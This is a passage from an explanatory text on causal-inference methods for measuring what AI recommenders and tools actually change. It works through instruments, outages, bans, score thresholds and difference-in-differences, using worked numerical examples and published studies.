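The calculation also assumes there are no defiers, meaning applications on which only the officer who consults less often opens the recommendation. Suppose one officer consults on all hard applications and 40% of easy ones, while another consults on no hard applications and 60% of easy ones. Their consultation rates are still 70% and 30%, but their accuracy is 81% and 76.5%. Dividing the 4.5-point difference in accuracy by the 0.4 difference in consultation rates gives 11.25 points, more than advice adds on either kind of application. The estimate is too high because it subtracts the gains on easy applications where only the second officer consults.

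With many officers, a weaker condition is enough: for each application, the officers who would consult on it must have a higher average consultation rate than those who would not. An analyst can sometimes detect a violation by using the instrument to estimate what share of the affected applications are of each kind. In the example, consulted hard applications make up 50% of the first officer's caseload and none of the second's. Dividing this 50-point difference by the 40-point difference in their overall consultation rates implies that 125% of the affected applications are hard, which is impossible. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues expect their version of this test to catch only gross violations.

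Coulibaly, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *A Sharp Test for the Judge Leniency Design*, developed a stricter test and applied it to court data, where it rejected the design for robbery, drug selling and drug possession. A rejection could mean that the judges ranked defendants differently or that another assumption failed, and the test can't show which. Differences in ranking may also cause little bias. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues cite a study of panels in which several judges decided the same case. The judges often violated the strict condition that they all rank defendants the same way, but not by enough to bias the estimates much.

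### A head office's decision

A branch may adopt a recommender because its head office has negotiated a licence or paid for training. The head office's decision can then serve as an instrument for the branch's adoption, provided that the decision doesn't depend on conditions at that branch and changes nothing else there.

*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2020) used this idea to study pricing software at German petrol stations. Such software can react to the market on its own as well as give advice, so it isn't strictly a recommender, but the selection problem is the same. A station with a skilled manager may be more likely to adopt the software and may also earn a different profit margin even without it.

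No public record showed which stations had adopted, so Assad and colleagues inferred adoption from prices. They had prices for every station in the country from January 2016 to December 2018, and looked for sudden changes in how many times a day a station changed its price, how large the changes were, and how fast it responded to a rival. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these measures changed suddenly within four weeks of each other. About 30% of stations met the test, mostly around the middle of 2017, when the software became widely available. The brands' own decisions were also unrecorded, so they used the share of a brand's stations that appeared to have adopted as the instrument.

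On this evidence, adoption raised the average margin by 0.8 cents per litre, or about 9%. Margins did not change significantly at stations with no competitor in their postcode. In areas with two stations, margins did not change if only one adopted but rose by 3.2 cents, or about 38%, if both did. In the final version, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) report the same pattern for areas with three stations, where margins rose only if all three adopted. The effect of one station's adoption therefore depends on what its neighbours do. In two-station areas, the increase began only about a year after both had adopted, so a study of the first few months would have missed it.

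The station-level estimate applies to stations that adopt the software only if their brand makes it easy. It may not hold for stations that would buy it without help.

The instrument fails if a brand changes other things when it introduces the software, such as its supply contracts or loyalty scheme, because the ratio would also include their effects. The share of adopting stations is also an imperfect sign of a brand's decision, because if a brand's stations are mostly in similar places, many could adopt independently in response to the same local conditions.

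Errors in identifying adopters could also inflate the estimate. If the price test missed 20% of real adopters and wrongly flagged 10% of other stations, the instrument would seem to change adoption by only 70% of the true amount. The estimate divides by this change, so it would be about 1.4 times too large. An agency that logs each consultation avoids this problem.

Assad and colleagues tried a second instrument, the availability and quality of local broadband, because most of the software needs a constant internet connection. The estimates were qualitatively similar but somewhat larger. Broadband could fail as an instrument if well-connected areas have different customers, even after adjustment for local demographics. The first instrument has a different weakness, so the agreement between the two is somewhat reassuring. However, eleven large brands run a large share of the stations, so thousands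 of stations represent far fewer independent head-office decisions.

### Outages

An outage takes a tool away from all its users at a moment they did not choose. In *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?*, Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025) used ChatGPT outages to study whether investors rely on it. According to SMU, the Singapore university where they did the research, trading volume on the New York Stock Exchange fell roughly 6% below its average during eight major outages between February and August 2023.

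*GenAI-Induced Retail Herding* (He, 2026) compares private investors' trading in five-minute intervals during 21 complete ChatGPT outages with their trading at matching times when ChatGPT was working. During the outages, their trading volume fell by 5.6% and their number of trades by 6.3%. Both results are statistically significant but not overwhelmingly so, at about 2.3 to 2.4 times their standard errors.

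Outages may not be random, because important news could send investors to both ChatGPT and the market, overloading ChatGPT and increasing trading. The extra trading would hide some of the fall caused by the outage. The result held when days with company news or major economic announcements were excluded, and a placebo test showed no significant effect.

These figures show the effect of losing access on all trading, including trades by people who never use ChatGPT. To estimate the effect on users, an analyst would need to know their share of the trading. If users accounted for 10% of the volume, a 5.6% fall would mean that they cut their trading by 56%, but if they accounted for half, the cut would be about 11%. Some users may also have switched to another chatbot, in which case the estimate reflects ChatGPT's advantage over the alternative. Trading volume also doesn't measure the quality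 of decisions. Cheng and colleagues come closer to measuring quality when they find that AI-assisted trading made share prices more informative in the long run.

An agency could use outages of its own recommender as an instrument, but officers might postpone difficult work until the service returns. Suppose 100 easy and 100 hard applications arrive during an outage, and officers postpone half of the hard ones. They decide 90 of the easy applications and 30 of the remaining 50 hard ones correctly, so their accuracy is 120 out of 150, or 80%. Their usual accuracy with the recommender available is 79.5%, so the tool appears slightly harmful.

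The analyst can correct this by grouping applications by when they arrived, not when officers decided them. Suppose officers later consult on 80% of the 50 postponed applications and get 34 of the 50 right. Accuracy for all 200 arrivals is then 77%, which is 2.5 points below usual, and the consultation rate is 20%, which is 30 points below the usual 50%. Dividing 2.5 by 0.3 gives about 8.3 points, the true average effect on the applications that lost a consultation because of the outage.

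Even this estimate measures the effect of suddenly losing the tool. In the fraction-problem trials described earlier, people who lost a chatbot without warning did worse than people who had never had one. If officers react the same way, an estimate based on outages will overstate the value of the advice to an agency that has never used it.

### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

Bans last longer than outages, which gives people time to adapt but also to find a way around them. Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT on 31 March 2023. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, compared hourly output on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, for more than 8,000 professional users in Italy and other European countries. Output in Italy fell by around 50% in the first two business days and then recovered. They also found greater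 use of tools for bypassing the ban.

A fall of 50% is hard to explain by lost assistance alone. Even if every ChatGPT user had stopped work completely, a fall that large would require those users to have normally produced half of all output. Some programmers may have spent the two days looking for a way to restore access, and coincidence is also a real possibility with only two days of data from one country.

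The same researchers later reached a different result with more data. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, examined the daily output of more than 36,000 users. The ban briefly increased the quantity and quality of less experienced programmers' output, while experienced programmers became less productive on routine tasks. Because the direction of the effect depended on programmers' experience, the first study's 50% is a poor guide to ChatGPT's value to programmers.

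Neither output figure measures the effect of using ChatGPT. To calculate that, researchers would need to know how many programmers used it before the ban and how many stopped. Programmers who value the tool highly have more reason to find a way around the ban, so those who stopped probably differ from those who kept using it. The resulting estimate would therefore leave out many of the most committed users, who may also benefit most.

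*Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) found that shares in Italian firms with high exposure to the technology did about 9% worse during the ban than shares in less exposed firms. This gap doesn't settle the matter, because it measures what investors expected the ban to cost, and they could have been wrong or reacting to the prospect of stricter regulation.

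### Sudden traffic to a product page

On Amazon, a page for winter gloves may recommend a hat. If a shopper clicks on the hat, the site can count the visit as a success for the recommender, but the shopper might have searched for a hat anyway. In *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data*, Sharma, Hofman and Watts (2015) tried to separate clicks that the recommender caused from clicks by shoppers who would have found the product anyway. They used the browsing records of 2.1 million people who had agreed to share them through a browser toolbar. The records covered 23.4 million visits to Amazon product pages over nine months.

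Sharma and colleagues looked for days when visits to a product jumped to at least five times their usual level, while direct visits to the products recommended on its page stayed fairly steady. The second condition matters because publicity can raise demand for both the product and those recommended with it. When the writer George Saunders appeared on television to promote a new book, for example, some viewers probably also looked for his earlier books. They found 4,774 jumps and kept the 4,314 in which direct visits to the recommended products had varied by no more than 30% of the size of the jump.

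The jump in visits is the instrument. Dividing the extra clicks by the extra visits gives the causal click rate. Suppose a page normally has 100 visits and 12 clicks on its recommendations a day, and a jump raises these to 1,100 visits and 42 clicks. The extra 1,000 visits produced 30 extra clicks, a rate of 3%. At that rate, the recommendations would cause 3 of the 12 clicks on a normal day. These invented figures match the study's main results, a causal rate of about 3% and a causal share of about a quarter.

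The rate comes from people who arrived during a jump, and they may not be typical. Someone following a link to a cheap e-book might buy it and leave, while a regular visitor might browse through recommendations they would never have searched for. In that case, the true share of causal clicks on normal days would be higher than a quarter. Sharma and colleagues checked the prices of 30 products by hand and found no noticeable change on the day of the jump. Leaving out the Christmas season also made little difference. But the products with jumps were more popular than average, e-books were over-represented, and a larger share of visitors than usual had a strong interest in that type of product.

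There is also reason to expect an error in the other direction, since the method estimates what would happen if one page lost its recommendations while the rest of the site kept them. If Amazon removed them all, shoppers would probably learn to search more. Extending the estimate to all recommendation traffic implies that the recommender causes about 8% of visits. Sharma and colleagues compare this with an experiment on a Latin American shopping site, where recommendations raised page views per user by 5% to 9%. The similarity is encouraging, but the site was different and the two percentages do not measure quite the same thing.

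Sharma, Hofman and Watts (2016), in *Split-door criterion*, extended the approach beyond sudden jumps. They searched for 15-day periods in which visits to a product showed no statistical relationship with direct visits to a product recommended on its page. If nothing drove demand for both products, the ordinary click rate in that period should equal the causal click rate. More than 7,000 of 114,000 candidate combinations passed this test, and their click rate was 2.6%, compared with 9.6% across all combinations.

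Researchers can use the data to test whether the two series of visits are related, though 15 days is a short time in which to detect a weak relationship. The method requires that everything affecting clicks on a recommendation also affects direct visits, but the data can't show this. The second study used the same browsing records as the first, so its similar results aren't an independent replication.

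Clicks are also easier to analyse than correct decisions, because a shop can often assume that a recommendation nobody saw produced no clicks. An officer who sees no advice still decides the application, and may decide it correctly.

### Scores that trigger an alert

Many recommenders calculate a score for every case but alert the user only when the score passes a threshold. Cases just above and just below the threshold should be almost the same, except that one group triggers the alert. A regression discontinuity design compares these two groups.

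Suppose the agency's recommender scores applications from 0 to 100 and displays an alert at 70. Just below 70, officers open the recommendation on 40% of applications and decide 68.2% of all applications correctly. Just above it, they open it on 80% and decide 71.4% correctly. The alert raises accuracy by 3.2 points and consultation by 40 points, so the effect of consulting is 3.2 / 0.4 = 8 points. This estimate applies to cases near the threshold where the alert prompts an officer to consult. The effect could be quite different for applications scoring 20 or 95.

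The analyst has to choose how close to the threshold the compared applications must be. Suppose applications become harder as the score rises, so that accuracy falls by 0.2 points for each point of score. If the analyst compares applications scoring 60 to 70 with those scoring 70 to 80, accuracy in the second group will be 2 points lower for reasons unrelated to the alert, which shrinks the jump to 1.2 points and the ratio to 3. Using only scores within 2 points of the threshold gives a ratio of 7. Fitting a separate line on each side and measuring the gap between the lines at the threshold removes this error if the lines have the right shape.

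Narrow windows contain few cases. If the agency's 2,000 applications had evenly spread scores, only 200 would fall within 10 points of the threshold on each side, and the ratio would have a standard error of more than 11 points. Sharma and colleagues describe a method for choosing the window by checking that characteristics recorded beforehand are unrelated to which side of the threshold a case falls on. An analyst should also check whether an unusual number of cases fall just to one side of the threshold, which would suggest that someone adjusted the inputs.

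A more basic problem is that the alert may itself be advice. An officer who sees a red warning learns that the recommender scored the application as risky, even without opening the recommendation. The 3.2-point jump is still the effect of the alert, but dividing it by the change in consultation no longer gives the effect of consulting. The same is true if every application scoring 70 or more also goes to a supervisor.

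This design could be used on a real recommender in the German mammography study, because the software also rated examinations in the control group, where radiologists saw no alerts. Researchers with the exact scores could check both groups for a jump in cancer detection at the alert threshold. A jump only in the AI group would be good evidence that the alert worked, while a jump in both would suggest that something else changed at the same score.

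### Randomness inside the algorithm

Some algorithms vary their output by chance. A language model may write two different explanations for the same application, and a ranking system may shuffle items with similar scores. *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms* (Athey, Imbens and Ji, 2026) treats each such event as an experiment on one person. To use this method, an organisation has to log an item that the algorithm could have shown but did not, and how likely that item was compared with the one shown.

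Suppose the agency's recommender drafts two explanations for each of the 1,000 consulted applications and shows one at random. The drafts vary in detail, and those for hard applications tend to be more detailed.

| Drafts written | Shown a detailed one, right | Shown a brief one, right |
|---|---|---|
| Both brief | none | 190 of 200 (95%) |
| Both detailed | 280 of 400 (70%) | none |
| One of each | 146 of 200 (73%) | 134 of 200 (67%) |
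| All | 426 of 600 (71%) | 324 of 400 (81%) |

Officers who saw a detailed explanation were right 10 points less often, because they had harder applications. But where the software wrote one draft of each kind, only chance determined which one the officer saw, and the detailed drafts raised accuracy by 6 points. In general,

effect = E[Y | detailed shown, brief unseen] − E[Y | brief shown, detailed unseen].

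The analyst drops applications with two drafts of the same kind, since they offer no comparison. The analyst doesn't need a record of difficulty, because the software wrote both drafts for the same application and officer.

If the algorithm favours one of the two items, the analyst weights each outcome by 1 divided by the probability that the algorithm would show what the officer saw. Some language models can output these probabilities. If the model used cannot, the organisation can rerun it on the same application until it has produced the kind of explanation the officer saw a set number of times, such as five. If that takes 20 runs, the weight is 20 / 5 = 4. The method becomes imprecise where one kind almost never appears, so Athey and colleagues recommend excluding those cases.

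The repeated runs must use the same model version, instructions and settings as the original. If a system always shows its first-ranked item, storing the second-ranked item is not enough, because the second never had a chance of appearing. Athey and colleagues propose checking that, among applications where 30% of the repeated runs produce a detailed explanation, about 30% of officers saw a detailed one.

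Analysts can also use the unseen drafts to detect selection. Among officers who saw a brief explanation, accuracy was 95% when the unseen draft was also brief and 67% when it was detailed. An explanation that nobody read can't have caused this 28-point difference, so the two groups of applications must have differed already. With such a gap, a simple comparison of detailed and brief explanations will mislead.

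The 6-point effect is the effect of detailed explanations as this software writes them. Those explanations may also be longer or more cautious, and the comparison doesn't separate the effects of these qualities from the effect of detail. The combined effect is often what an agency needs if it plans to instruct the same software to write more detailed explanations, but it may not carry over to another system. Athey and colleagues illustrate the method with a mathematical model of appeals for loans, so how well the method works on the logs of a working recommender is still an open question.

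This approach identifies the effect of what the officer was shown, not the effect of choosing to consult the recommender. Officers had opened the recommendation on all 1,000 applications in the table, so none of the decisions was made without it. Detailed explanations could be 6 points better than brief ones whether the recommender as a whole helped or did harm.

Chance variation can help measure the effect of consulting only if it changes whether officers consult. For example, the software might show a prompt beside each application, with wording chosen at random, and one wording might lead officers to open the recommendation more often. The agency could use the wording as an instrument as long as it revealed nothing about the application.

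## When does comparing adopters before and after adoption work?

An agency with no instrument may still have records from before anyone used the recommender. Suppose a second agency lets each department decide whether to adopt a recommender, and some departments adopt it at the start of year 3.

| Departments | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopters | 67% | 70% | 78% |
| Non-adopters | 74% | 75% | 79% |
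| Gap | −7 points | −5 points | −1 point |

In year 3, the adopters are 1 point less accurate than the other departments, so comparing the two groups in that year alone would make the recommender look slightly harmful. The adopters gained 8 points between years 2 and 3, but the other departments gained 4 points without the recommender, perhaps because the applications got easier. Difference-in-differences subtracts the change among non-adopters from the change among adopters, here (78 − 70) − (79 − 75) = +4 points.

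The gap of −5 points in year 2 can't be an effect of the recommender, because nobody had it yet. It is pure selection bias. Difference-in-differences assumes that this bias stays the same, and so subtracts −5 from the year 3 gap of −1. The analyst doesn't need to know why the adopters were less accurate. They may have weaker staff or harder applications, as long as the disadvantage doesn't grow or shrink. In general, with Y(0) again standing for the outcome without the recommender,

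estimate = effect on adopters + (change in Y(0) among adopters − change in Y(0) among non-adopters).

The design works if the part in brackets is zero, meaning that adopters and non-adopters would have changed by the same amount without the recommender. This assumption is called parallel trends. No data can confirm it, because nobody observes how the adopters would have done in year 3 without the recommender.

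Whether trends are parallel can depend on whether changes are measured in percentage points or as relative changes. The non-adopters' error rate fell from 25% to 21%, a drop of 4 points, or 16% in relative terms. Suppose that without the recommender the adopters' error rate would also have fallen by 16%, from 30% to 25.2%. Their accuracy would then have been 74.8%, and the effect of the recommender is +3.2 points instead of +4. The choice of units matters less when the two groups start with similar error rates.

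The coming adoption must also not affect decisions in the baseline year. If departments put off their hardest applications in year 2 to wait for the recommender, their accuracy that year would be unusually high and the estimate too low. *Two-Way Fixed Effects and Differences-in-Differences with Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (2021) notes that the standard notation implicitly rules out such anticipation, so an analyst can easily overlook this assumption. Using an earlier baseline year avoids the problem if the analyst knows roughly when people began to prepare.

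The +4 points is the average effect of adoption across all the adopters' applications. If officers consulted the recommender on half of them, the effect per consulted application is 4 / 0.5 = +8 points. As with a randomised offer, this division is valid only if adoption has no effect on applications where officers don't consult the recommender.

### Trends that began before adoption

The adopters in the table were already catching up between years 1 and 2, when they gained 3 points and the others gained 1. If they had kept gaining 2 points more per year than the others, they would have improved by 6 points in year 3 without the recommender, so its effect would be only +2 points, or +4 per consulted application. If they had finished catching up by year 2, the original estimate of +4 points would be right. Two years of earlier data aren't enough to tell which is true.

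Extending the earlier trend can also make the estimate worse, because managers often look for a new tool after a bad spell. Suppose a group of departments is usually right on 75% of applications, falls to 69% in a year with many odd cases, adopts a recommender that has no effect, and returns to 75%. If other departments stay at 75% throughout, difference-in-differences gives an effect of +6 points. An analyst who extended the downward trend would predict 63% without the recommender and report +12. Economists call a drop just before adoption Ashenfelter's dip, after Orley Ashenfelter, who noticed that people's earnings tended to fall shortly before they joined job-training programmes. With several earlier years of data, the analyst could see that the bad year was unusual and use the years before it as the baseline.

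An event-study plot can reveal such patterns. For each period, it shows the gap between adopters and non-adopters minus the gap just before adoption. In the table's example, the points are −2 for year 1, 0 for year 2 by definition, and +4 for year 3. If trends were parallel before adoption, the points for those periods should be close to zero. A steady slope in them suggests that the groups were already diverging or converging, and a sudden drop suggests a bad spell.

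The adoption of Airbnb's pricing algorithm shows how much these earlier trends can matter. From November 2015, hosts could let the algorithm set their nightly price. *Can an Artificial Intelligence Algorithm Mitigate Racial Economic Inequality?* compares properties whose hosts switched it on with properties whose hosts did not. The sample covered 9,396 properties in seven American cities, and the hosts of 2,118 adopted the algorithm before September 2017. On Airbnb's forum, hosts who favoured it said it saved them time and effort, while others distrusted it or thought its prices too low.

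*Web Appendix for Can an AI Algorithm Mitigate Racial Economic Inequality?* reports event-study estimates from the raw sample, from a sample that weights properties by their propensity scores, and from one that matches adopters to similar non-adopters. The figures show how much the gap in daily revenue between adopters and non-adopters differed from its level in the month before adoption.

| Time | Raw | Weighted | Matched |
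|---|---|---|---|
| Six or more months before | −$11.06 | −$0.83 | −$1.32 |
| Four months before | −$7.15 | +$0.63 | −$1.04 |
| Two months before | −$5.14 | +$1.58 | −$1.11 |
| After adoption | +$0.24 | +$6.40 | +$4.57 |

In the raw sample, adopters' revenue was rising relative to other hosts' for months before they switched the algorithm on, so the estimated effect depends on the baseline. It is $0.24 a day compared with the last month before adoption, but $11.30 compared with the period six or more months before. If the earlier rise would have continued without the algorithm, the algorithm reduced revenue. After weighting, the same two baselines give $6.40 and about $7.20, so the choice of baseline hardly matters.

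The weights came from more than 40 characteristics of the property, host and neighbourhood. After weighting, adopters' and non-adopters' earnings had to change in the same way without adoption, but they could differ in amount. *Sensitivity Analysis for Treatment Effects in Difference-in-Differences Models using Riesz Representation* (2025) describes this as conditional parallel trends, meaning that among units with the same characteristics before adoption, adopters and non-adopters would have changed equally on average without adoption.

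The weighted comparison passed the test for earlier trends, but its monthly estimates have standard errors of $2 to $3, so the test could have missed a drift of $4 or $5, which is large compared with the estimated effect of $6.40. The matched estimate is lower, perhaps partly because matching left out adopters who had no similar non-adopter.

In the published result, adopters' nightly price fell by 5.7% and their daily revenue rose by 8.6%. Every host had access to the algorithm, so this is the effect of using it rather than of having access. The revenue gain may include bookings that adopters' lower prices drew from neighbouring non-adopters, and any loss to non-adopters makes the adopters' relative gain look larger.

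### Changes that affect one sector

Difference-in-differences subtracts permanent differences between sectors, but a change in one sector can bias it if adopters and non-adopters do different shares of their work in that sector. Suppose the recommender has no effect, but a new law simplifies retail applications and raises accuracy on them by 5 points in every department. If retail makes up 80% of the adopters' work and 20% of the non-adopters', the adopters gain 4 points and the non-adopters gain 1, so the estimated effect is +3 points.

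An analyst can avoid this error by comparing adopters only with non-adopters in the same sector and period. In a regression, this means including a separate constant for each combination of sector and year. However, sectors where every department adopted, or none did, then no longer contribute to the estimate.

Humlum and Vestergaard (*Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, 2026) used this kind of comparison to study whether AI chatbots had changed earnings in Denmark. In late 2024, they surveyed about 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 occupations, including accounting, teaching and software development. They linked the answers to official monthly records of earnings and hours, and compared adopters with non-adopters in the same occupation and month.

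Both workers and employers influenced who adopted chatbots. About 43% of employers encouraged their use, but 41% of workers had used one for work even where their employer provided no encouragement, chatbot or training. Adopters whose employers encouraged use earned about 9% more than non-users whose employers did not, and adopters without encouragement earned about 4% more than those same non-users. These gaps already existed before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and adopters' earnings did not change relative to the non-users' afterward.

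Adopters' earnings were already growing slightly faster than non-adopters' before the release, so Humlum and Vestergaard report two versions of their estimate. One follows the earnings gap month by month and rules out effects above 3%. The other subtracts the earlier trend and rules out average effects above 2%. Subtracting the trend is the same correction that reduced the agency's estimate from +4 to +2, and it also assumes that the trend would have continued.

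For workers, this is an effect of use, but "use" includes trying a chatbot once. In workplaces with no employer initiative, about one user in six used a chatbot daily. If daily use raised earnings by 5% and lighter use did nothing, the average effect would be under 1%, too small for the main comparison to detect. Humlum and Vestergaard looked separately at daily users, and at people who said they saved more than an hour a day, and again found no change in earnings. They also found no detectable change in employment at workplaces that encouraged use. That result is closer to an effect of access.

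The study had no record of when each person started, so it treated November 2022 as everyone's starting date. Someone who first used a chatbot in 2024 therefore counts as an adopter for more than a year before using one, which pulls the average estimated effect towards zero. People who had already adopted by the 2023 survey showed no earnings gain either, so late starters probably don't explain the lack of a gain.

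Difference-in-differences also misses any effect that adopters and non-adopters share. If chatbots had raised everyone's earnings by 3%, the estimate would be zero. Some non-users were affected, since 10% of teachers who had never used a chatbot reported new work because of AI, much of it monitoring and responding to pupils' use. However, the 11 occupations together kept a stable 20% share of all earnings and hours in Denmark, which is evidence against a large effect confined to those occupations.

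Adoption could have changed users' work without changing their earnings. Many users reported saving time, and most said they spent it on other tasks. Employers may not have paid more for the extra output, or users may have overestimated it.

The survey's late date makes another of its results hard to interpret. By December 2024, adopters' working time in their current occupation had risen by about 4% of a full-time job relative to non-adopters', which suggests that more adopters had changed occupation. Chatbots may have helped people move into new fields, or people who had recently moved may have turned to chatbots because they were new to the work. Humlum and Vestergaard acknowledge both possibilities. The lack of an earlier trend doesn't distinguish between them, because a worker who changed occupation in 2023 and then started using a chatbot would count as an adopter from the beginning.

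### Cases that move after adoption

Managers may change which departments handle which applications once some departments have a recommender. Suppose the adopters and the non-adopters each start with half easy and half hard applications, and officers are right on 90% of the easy ones and 60% of the hard ones. After adoption, managers send more easy applications to the adopters, so hard ones make up 40% of the adopters' work and 60% of the others'. The adopters' accuracy rises from 75% to 78% and the others' falls from 75% to 72%. Difference-in-differences gives +6 points, even though the recommender had no effect on accuracy. If those shares were reversed, the same calculation would give −6.

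An analyst can check for this problem by making the same before-and-after comparison for the cases' recorded characteristics. If the share of adopters' applications that are hard changes when they adopt, part of the change in accuracy comes from the change in cases. If the agency's old routing rules were clear, the analyst can correct for this by counting each application under the department that would have received it under those rules.

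Some workplaces have little room for such re-routing. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023) studied a tool that suggests replies to customer-support agents while they chat with small businesses about software. The company sent each chat to whichever agent was free, without screening it first, so agents with the tool had no obvious way to get easier problems.

### Reforms that arrive together

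A law often introduces a recommendation along with many other changes. In June 2011, Kentucky began to recommend that judges release defendants without requiring money if an algorithm rated them as low or moderate risk. The bill that introduced this recommendation was about 150 pages long. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, tried to separate the recommendation's effect from the effects of the bill's other changes.

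The legislature made the choice, so the results can't reflect which judges liked algorithms. But the change covered the whole state at once and left no courts for comparison, so Albright compared types of case. Defendants scored from 0 to 24 points, and the new recommendation applied only to scores below 14. Cases scoring 14 or more, which the algorithm rated as high risk, had no recommendation before or after. After June 2011, release without money bail rose by 15 percentage points among low- and moderate-risk cases relative to high-risk ones, an increase of about half from a base of 31%.

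Kentucky had changed how it calculated the score in March 2011, so Albright had less than three months of comparable data from before the reform. The event-study estimates for those months were close to zero, but the period was too short to reveal a slow trend. That limitation matters less here than it would at Airbnb, because the rate jumped as soon as the law took effect, which a slow trend would not cause. Judges also kept treating high-risk defendants much as before, so they don't seem to have become harsher with them to make up for leniency elsewhere.

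Two other parts of the bill could have distorted the comparison. It directed police to issue citations instead of making arrests for many minor offences, which would have changed the mix of people who came before a judge. Albright therefore removed those offences from the data for both periods. The bill also required judges to consider the risk level, which had been optional, so part of the 15-point rise could have come from judges hearing the risk level more often.

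To separate these effects, Albright looked at the boundary between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation does not. After the reform, the low-risk label increased the probability of release without money bail by 9.9 percentage points at that boundary. Before the reform, the increase was 2.0 points smaller, or about 80% as large. If judges who heard the label responded to it equally in both periods, then judges heard it in about 80% of cases before the reform.

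The boundary between moderate and high risk then gives the effect of the recommendation:

- After the reform, cases just below 14 points were 12.7 points more likely to get release without money bail than cases just above. This gap includes the effects of the recommendation, the label and a difference in criminal records.
- Before the reform, the gap was 6.5 points, with no recommendation.
- The difference, 6.2 points, is the effect of the recommendation if judges had always heard the label.

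If judges had heard the label in only 80% of cases, part of the 6.2 points comes from hearing it more often. Even if the label accounted for all of the earlier 6.5 points, its full effect would be 6.5 / 0.8, or about 8.1 points. Hearing it in the other 20% of cases would then add 1.6 points, leaving 4.6 for the recommendation. The rate of release without money bail was 16% just above the boundary, so 4.6 to 6.2 points is an increase of roughly 30% to 40%, the range that Albright reports.

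This is an effect of offering the recommendation, since judges could override it by giving a reason as short as "flight risk" and the records don't show what they discussed on each call. It shows that decisions changed, but not whether they improved. Albright suggests that judges became more lenient because the recommendation protected them from blame if a released defendant later missed court or committed a crime.

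### A third difference

Sometimes a comparison within the adopting departments can remove the effect of another reform. Suppose the adopters also got new managers in the year they adopted, and the recommender covers business applications but not personal ones. Accuracy on business applications rises by 7 points more in adopting departments than elsewhere, and accuracy on personal applications rises by 3 points more. The recommender can't have advised anyone on the personal applications, so the analyst attributes those 3 points to the managers. Subtracting them leaves +4. Economists call this a triple difference:

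effect = (difference-in-differences on covered cases) − (difference-in-differences on uncovered cases).

This comparison assumes that the new managers helped equally with both kinds of application and that the recommender did not affect the cases it doesn't cover. If the recommender saves officers time that they then spend on personal applications, some of the 3 points are due to it and the estimate of +4 is too low.

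The Airbnb study uses the same arithmetic to test whether the pricing algorithm helped Black hosts more than White hosts. Before Airbnb introduced the algorithm, White hosts earned $12.16 more a day than Black hosts with similar properties in similar places. Among adopters, that gap shrank by 71.3%, or nearly $9. This comparison cancels out anything else that raised all adopters' revenue equally. But the gap among all hosts widened, because Black hosts were less likely to adopt the algorithm. The sample's averages imply that about 15% of Black hosts adopted it, compared with 24% of White hosts.

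Estimating a triple difference takes much more data than estimating a difference-in-differences. The tests for trends before adoption among Black hosts have standard errors of about $4 to $7, so they could easily miss a drift as large as the $9 result. The researchers also had to infer each host's race from a profile photo, using software that was 92.5% accurate in tests.

### Departments that adopt at different times

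The examples so far have had a single starting date. When departments adopt at different times, analysts have often fitted a regression with a constant for each department, a constant for each year, and one coefficient for having the recommender. The estimate from this regression, called two-way fixed effects, can be badly wrong if the recommender's effect changes over time.

Suppose accuracy without the recommender would be 70% every year, and the recommender adds 2 percentage points in a department's first year with it and 8 in the second, as officers learn to use it.

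| Departments | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopted in year 2 | 70% | 72% | 78% |
| Adopted in year 3 | 70% | 70% | 72% |

The recommender helps in every year that a department has it, by an average of 4 points. But with two groups of equal size, the regression gives an estimate of −1.

This happens because the regression averages two comparisons. Between years 1 and 2, it compares the early adopters' gain of 2 points with the late adopters' gain of zero, which correctly gives +2. Between years 2 and 3, only the late adopters change status, so the regression compares them with the early adopters. The late adopters gain 2 points, while the early adopters gain 6 because they are getting better at using the recommender. The result is 2 − 6 = −4, and the average of +2 and −4 is −1. The economist Andrew Goodman-Bacon showed in 2021 that the regression's estimate is always a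 weighted average of two-group comparisons like these. If the effect were the same in every year, the second comparison would not bias the estimate.

*Difference-in-Differences with Multiple Time Periods* (2018), by the econometricians Brantly Callaway and Pedro Sant'Anna, avoids the faulty comparison. Their method estimates a separate effect for each group of adopters in each period,

ATT(g, t) = E[Y_t(g) − Y_t(∞) | first adopted in period g],

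where Y_t(g) is the outcome in period t after adopting in period g, and Y_t(∞) is the outcome with no adoption at all. To estimate it, the analyst takes the group's change since the period before it adopted and subtracts the change among units that have not adopted by period t. Units that adopted earlier never serve as the comparison group.

If the agency also has departments that never adopt and stay at 70%, the method gives +2 for the early adopters' first year, +8 for their second, and +2 for the late adopters' first year. The analyst can then average these effects as the question requires. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (2022) describes averaging by time since adoption, which here gives +2 for the first year and +8 for the second. Without departments that never adopt, every department has the recommender by year 3, so the analyst can estimate only the early adopters'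 first-year effect of +2, even though an ordinary regression would still produce a single estimate.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues had to deal with staggered adoption in their data on 5,172 support agents. Managers chose who got the tool and when, mostly between autumn 2020 and the following winter. Agents needed a three-hour training session to get access, only two people led the sessions, and the company had budgeted for a limited number of users, so agents on the same team started at different times.

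Managers seem to have given the tool to stronger agents. Those who would later get it already resolved 2.0 customer problems an hour, compared with 1.7 for those who never got it. Agents with the tool resolved 2.5, so comparing them with agents who never got it gives a gain of 0.8. Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated a gain of 0.47 after adjusting for differences between months and locations, but not between agents. The estimate fell to 0.30, or 15%, once they compared each agent with their own earlier performance and allowed for experience. Several methods designed for staggered adoption gave similar results, so changes in the tool's effect don't seem to have biased the ordinary regression here.

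Including a constant for each agent removes the stronger agents' permanent advantage, but it doesn't correct for managers picking agents who were about to improve. To check for this, the researchers used the date an agent's team first got the tool as an instrument for when the agent started using it. The estimated effects on chat length and chats handled per hour were almost identical to the main estimates, but the effect on problems resolved per hour rose from 0.30 to 0.55. These results show no sign that picking improving agents inflated the main estimate, but the size of the gain remains uncertain.

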